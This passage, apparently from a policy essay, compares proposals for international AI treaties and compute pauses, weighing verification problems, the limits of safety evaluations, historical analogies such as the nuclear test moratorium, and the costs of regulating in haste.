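2. They open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential information about powerful systems and warn each other about large training runs.
3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to verify them.
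4. The full agreement takes effect and other countries join.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe while the halt lasts.
6. Countries build it once they have solved those problems.

The early steps could shorten the wait for effective controls, because inspectors would already know where many chips are and have tested their methods. Some, such as tracking chips domestically, need no agreement. But MIRI gives no dates for any step, and moving from the second step to the third requires both governments to accept limits that neither currently wants.

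The draft is most likely to stall over verification. Developers of medium-sized models would have to report their code and data, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each run on site. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Inspectors might be able to check chips without seeing much of the model, but Scher and colleagues say the remote methods are at an early stage and inspectors would need physical access at first.

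The agreement would also have no expiry date, which suits its purpose but could prolong the talks, as Bearce and colleagues' study suggests. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but would first have to give up its large chip clusters.

### A treaty that limits AI only if tests show danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which AI safety institutes would set a computing threshold. Developers whose models exceed it would have to let the institutes examine those models during training and let accredited auditors check their security and management. The treaty would not ban any model in advance, but if an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Members would need to include the United States and China.

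A conditional rule could be easier to negotiate, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is could still agree on what to do if a test showed it was dangerous. It would also save time later, since a pause would need no new talks. Scholefield and colleagues also want companies to report harmful incidents, which could draw attention to the danger sooner. They suggest starting at once with measures that countries can take alone, such as requiring data centres to report how much computing their customers use.

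The tests are the weak point. Britain's AI safety institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, and small changes to a question can alter a model's score. A good score on a test of dangerous knowledge does not prove that a model is dangerous either, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues would require developers to convince the institutes that a model is acceptable, but a government that did not want to pause its leading company could still dispute the result. The parties would then argue about whether AI is dangerous after the first failed audit instead of during the negotiations, although by then they would at least have inspectors and a procedure.

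| Proposal | Stages it could shorten | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Chatham House's ready-made texts | Talks to adopted text | The wait for a crisis; ratification |
| Chatham House's crisis powers | Entry into force to effective controls | International agreement |
| MIRI's draft and staged path | Talks to adopted text; entry into force to effective controls | The decision to negotiate limits; national approval |
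| Conditional treaty | Entry into force to effective controls; perhaps early warning to salience | American and Chinese willingness to join; ratification |

None of the proposals would do much to shorten the stage that took longest for the NPT, when governments were not yet ready to accept the same terms. In the rough worked example in the section on forecasts, halving the typical negotiation from four years to two would raise the overall chance of a timely treaty from 18% to about 30%. Leaving the negotiation at four years but doubling the chance of serious talks, from 40% to 80%, would raise it to 36%. On those assumptions, making governments willing to talk would help at least as much as making the talks faster.

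### Slowing AI development

The other way to pass the timing test is to lengthen the available time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of technical and legal controls that would stop training runs above a critical amount of computing.

A pause by one country alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two countries enforced it worldwide. If treaty talks take about four years, a six-month pause would cover an eighth of that time.

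The shortest case in the worked example allows two years to reach a treaty. Assuming serious talks, a six-month pause would raise the chance of a signed treaty from 5% to 13%, and a two-year pause would raise it to 50%. But the two-year pause depends on an agreement between the same two governments whose slowness is the problem.

A temporary pause might still be easier to agree on than a permanent treaty. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons, without signing anything, while they negotiated a ban. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. The pause was easier to check because other countries could detect most large tests from far away. A large training run inside an ordinary data centre is harder to detect, so an AI pause would first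 need some of the chip tracking MIRI proposes.

Waiting until the danger is clearer would also make a pause harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive monitoring. By then there will also be more chips to find, and governments may have built secret data centres.

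Export controls can keep rivals further behind, which increases the time gained by a one-country pause. But they may also convince those rivals that the aim is to win, which makes a joint pause harder to negotiate.

### The case against haste

Rules that governments write in a hurry may be badly designed, as Wilkinson and colleagues themselves warn. They note that after 2008 poorer countries had to live with financial rules they had little part in writing. They recommend doing the slow work before the crisis, but that helps only if governments prepare for the right crisis. Congress had a drug bill ready in 1962, but it was mainly about prices and whether drugs worked. A treaty built around large training runs could be just as badly matched to an accident involving thousands of small AI agents.

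Computing thresholds could also make the rules apply to the wrong models. Researchers have observed that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, but that pattern could stop holding. Developers already improve some models by letting them compute for longer when answering a question, which a limit on training does not count. Scholefield and colleagues call thresholds necessary but imperfect, and would let the institutes add other measures. Some researchers want to revise the thresholds every couple of months.

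Frequent revision addresses the complaint about rigidity, but it gives a small group of officials much power over an industry. MIRI's draft gives them the most, since its technical body could decide which research people may do. Scher and colleagues admit that monitoring chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence controlled by one company would concentrate power far more. Even if they are right, the risk of government abuse is still a reason for strong courts and narrow powers within the agreement, and the draft leaves these safeguards mostly to each country.

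Regulating in haste can also deprive people of a technology's benefits. After the 1962 drug law, the number of new medicines reaching the American market each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that patients lost more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding useless ones. His critics answered that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before the law and also fell in Britain, where the rules were looser. The law probably explains part of the decline. It is hard to count the patients who would have benefited from drugs that companies never developed.

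A halt on advanced AI could cost far more than that, because people use AI in almost every kind of work. MIRI's draft would allow specialised systems for tasks such as medical diagnosis, but Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up other benefits. They think this is worth it because many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would reasonably reject a halt lasting decades, but might still accept the conditional treaty, which restricts a model only after an audit finds a problem.

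Expiry dates can limit the damage from a hasty rule. The Treasury's power to buy bank assets, which Congress granted for a limited time, ended in October 2010. Lawmakers could also set expiry dates for emergency AI powers, so that officials have to justify keeping them once they know more. But a rule can also expire while the danger remains, after the public has stopped paying attention.
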